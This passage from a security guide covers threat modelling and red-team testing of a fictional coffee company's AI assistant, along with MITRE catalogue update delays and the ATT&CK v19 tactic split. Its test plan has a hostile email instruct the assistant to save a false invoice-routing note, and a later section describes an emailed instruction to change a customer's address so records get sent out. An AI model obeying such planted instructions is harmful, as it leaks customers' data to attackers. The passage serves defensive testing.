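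Until a team knows its own tool's error rates, it is safer for analysts to finish their lists before they see the model's. Otherwise they may spend their time correcting the model's list and overlook what it omits. The model's list can also serve as the second list in the calculation above, but if the model and the analyst learned from the same published examples, their lists will overlap more than the formula assumes.

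### Turning a listed technique into a test

In an emulation, a team rehearses a known attack on its own system. For ordinary systems, testers can start with Atomic Red Team, a library of tests matched to ATT&CK techniques. Its website now shows when each test last changed and which techniques have no test, according to Red Canary's *Atomic Newsletter* (2026).

MITRE's work on emulation for AI systems is at an earlier stage. Cunningham and Dotter describe guidance, best practices and a structure for playbooks, along with scripts for prompt injection against company chatbots. Teams with agents will probably have to write their own tests for memory and tools.

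The coffee company could test path P2, in which a hostile email plants a note, as follows:

1. Set up a copy of the assistant with invented customer records.
2. Write an email that tells the assistant to save a false note about where to send invoices.
3. Ask a question that should retrieve the email.
4. Start a new session, ask for an invoice and see where the assistant tries to send it.
5. Repeat the test with different emails, then run all of them again with the defences switched off.

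A successful test proves that the attack path exists, but testers need a log of every step to interpret a failed one.

| Where the attack stopped | What the failure supports |
|---|---|
| The filter removed the email | The filter catches this wording |
| The search didn't retrieve the email | Very little, because the model never saw the attack |
| The model read the email but saved no note | The model resisted this wording on this run |
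| The assistant used the note, but the tool server refused to send the invoice | The server's rule works for this request, whatever the model writes |

The runs without defences show how effective the attack is. If it succeeds in only 5% of them, twenty runs in which it fails with the defences on are very little evidence that the defences work, because the same result would occur 36% of the time even if the defences did nothing.

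Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, warn that an attack success rate describes one test session and may not be reproducible. They also recommend attacks that suit the product, because a banking chatbot's score can mislead if the prompts have nothing to do with banking. The hostile emails that the coffee company uses for testing should therefore look like enquiries about coffee machines.

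### Release dates and import delays

A sound threat model can go out of date when the catalogues it uses change, even if the system doesn't. ATT&CK is the most regularly updated of the three. Its major releases since October 2023 have come 168 to 191 days apart, according to MITRE's *Version History* (2026) and the notes for version 20. The smaller releases in between mostly fix errors.

MITRE updated ATLAS irregularly until 2026. Its list of updates has 18 entries from June 2021 to October 2025, with gaps of up to seven months. A team that checked the list twice a year would have missed little in 2024, but regular checks are more worthwhile now that releases are monthly.

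D3FEND imports both catalogues, and the dates in MITRE's change log reveal how long this takes for ATT&CK.

| ATT&CK version | Release | Import into D3FEND | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 23 April 2024 | 10 July 2024 | 78 days |
| 16 | 31 October 2024 | 20 December 2024 | 50 days |
| 17 | 22 April 2025 | None listed | – |
| 18 | 28 October 2025 | 31 March 2026 | 154 days |
| 19 | 28 April 2026 | 31 July 2026 | 94 days |
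| 20 | 13 October 2026 | None by 30 November 2026 | At least 48 days |

The four completed imports of ATT&CK into D3FEND took 94 days on average. In the 350 days between the releases of ATT&CK versions 18 and 20, D3FEND had the latest major version for only 102 days. Adding links to defences can take even longer.

MITRE has been quicker to import ATLAS into D3FEND. Vectra AI dates ATLAS 5.1.0 to November 2025, and MITRE imported 5.1.1 on 16 December, so the delay was at most about six weeks. But MITRE was already finishing the July 2026 release of ATLAS when it imported the June one on 31 July, so a team should look up new AI attacks in ATLAS itself.

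### How the April 2026 split broke stored mappings

Version 19 of MITRE ATT&CK split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth, for avoiding notice, and Defense Impairment, for disabling or breaking defences. The distinction is useful, but many companies had stored the old identifiers in alarms, reports and threat models. Elastic's guide for users of its security software, *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, explains what they had to change.

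| Stored reference | Change in version 19 | Result for the company |
|---|---|---|
| TA0005, Defense Evasion | MITRE reused the identifier for Stealth | A search still works, but its meaning has changed |
| T1562, T1562.001 and T1562.006 | MITRE merged them into T1685, Disable or Modify Tools | Software can flag the old identifiers as invalid |
| Other sub-techniques of T1562 | MITRE gave them new identifiers under Defense Impairment | Someone has to find each replacement |
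| Some other Defense Evasion techniques | MITRE moved them to Execution, Lateral Movement or Privilege Escalation | The stored tactic is wrong |

The reused identifier is the most troublesome because it causes no visible error. Suppose the coffee company has an alarm for anyone who switches off the tool server's log. Before the split, that alarm was filed under TA0005. Elastic notes that each past alert keeps its own copy of the mapping, so a search for TA0005 now returns old alerts about disabled logs together with new ones about hidden files. A manager who used that search to compare March with September could mistake the relabelling for a fall in attacks.

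D3FEND stayed on version 18 until the end of July, so a team that promptly adopted T1685 could not look it up there for about three months.

Other releases have caused different kinds of disruption. In October 2024, MITRE removed Azure AD, Office 365 and Google Workspace from the platforms in ATT&CK, which affected anyone who filtered techniques by those names. A year later, it introduced the new detection strategies. Inside Cybersecurity's *New threat detection taxonomy in ATT&CK framework* quotes ATT&CK's lead, Adam Pennington, as calling them the most significant update to its defensive side since 2020 "in terms of breaking things".

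A team can limit the damage by storing each technique's name and catalogue version beside its identifier. A reader can still understand "T1562, Impair Defenses, ATT&CK 18.1" after the identifier disappears. MITRE also publishes a machine-readable list of changes with each release. Its *ATLAS* page lists the code repository for ATT&CK Sync, which helps organisations bring version updates into their own systems.

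None of these changes altered an attack or weakened a control. The coffee company's alarm still went off when someone disabled the log, so the company could correct the labels at its next routine review.

### What should reopen a threat model?

Changes to the system are more urgent. Srivastava and colleagues say that red teaming has to recur, especially after a structural change to the application. For the coffee company, the main triggers would be:

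| Event | Paths to reopen | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A new model version | P1, P2, P4 and H1 | Repeat the tests that depend on the model's choices |
| A new tool, such as a calendar | P1, P2 and P4 | Can the tool carry data out through its invitations? |
| A new data source, such as suppliers' brochures | P1, P2 and P3 | Who can write to it, and does its text go through the filter? |
| A new permission, such as editing customer addresses | P1 and H1 | Does any defence rely on the assistant not having it? |
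| A new catalogue entry | Paths with a matching step | Would the existing defences stop this variant? |
| An incident or near miss | The path it took, or a new one | Why did the team miss it or underestimate it? |

The effect of a new permission is easy to miss. The address rule lets the server send a customer's records only to the address on file. If the company later allows the assistant to update addresses, an attacker could email it instructions to change the address and then send the records there. The rule's code would be the same and its test would still pass, but the rule would no longer protect the records. The team can catch this if it has written down the assumption that the assistant can't edit addresses.

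Some changes arrive without an announcement, so the company also has to monitor behaviour between reviews. Useful signs include:

- more requests that the tool server refuses, which may mean that the model has changed or someone is attacking it
- more notes saved after the assistant has read outside text
- staff who approve messages much faster than before
- different results on a fixed set of test prompts that the company runs every day

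Normal variation can set off false alarms. Suppose the daily set contains 100 ambiguous requests, and the assistant usually asks for clarification on 90% of them. If the results are independent, the number of requests on which it asks for clarification falls between about 84 and 96 on most days. A count of 87 needs no response, but a count of 75 is a good reason to check for an unannounced update.

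### Is constant revision too expensive?

Scandariato and colleagues estimated that one analyst would need up to 7 working days to analyse every applicable threat in their smallest diagram and up to 26 for the largest. A month has about 21 working days, so one analyst couldn't repeat the larger analysis for every release of ATLAS. Developers who change prompts and tools each week would also have good reason to ignore a process that interrupted every change.

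The usual reply is that a team needs to revisit only the affected paths. When the coffee company adds a data source, it doesn't need to revisit the direct attacks in P4. A new model version affects four of the five paths, but the company can automate most of those tests and doesn't have to redraw the diagram. The 26-day figure is also based on the analyst treating every element separately. The student teams grouped similar elements and spent about 25 person-hours on average, half of that time writing up the threats.

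A team can also narrow the work by deciding what matters most before it looks for threats. Tuma and colleagues compared ordinary STRIDE with a variant that does this. The team using the variant found twice as many high-priority threats, while the STRIDE team found more medium- and low-priority ones and finished early. The two teams were equally productive. The result is only suggestive, because only one team used each method and the variant's team had an extra member.

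In a partial review, a team can revisit only the paths it has already recorded. The coffee company's first version had no path through the browser window, and no review of its existing paths would have added one. The company should repeat the whole search occasionally, perhaps once a year and whenever a new trust boundary appears. If someone who hasn't seen the current list does the search, the company can also compare the two lists and estimate again how many threats are missing.
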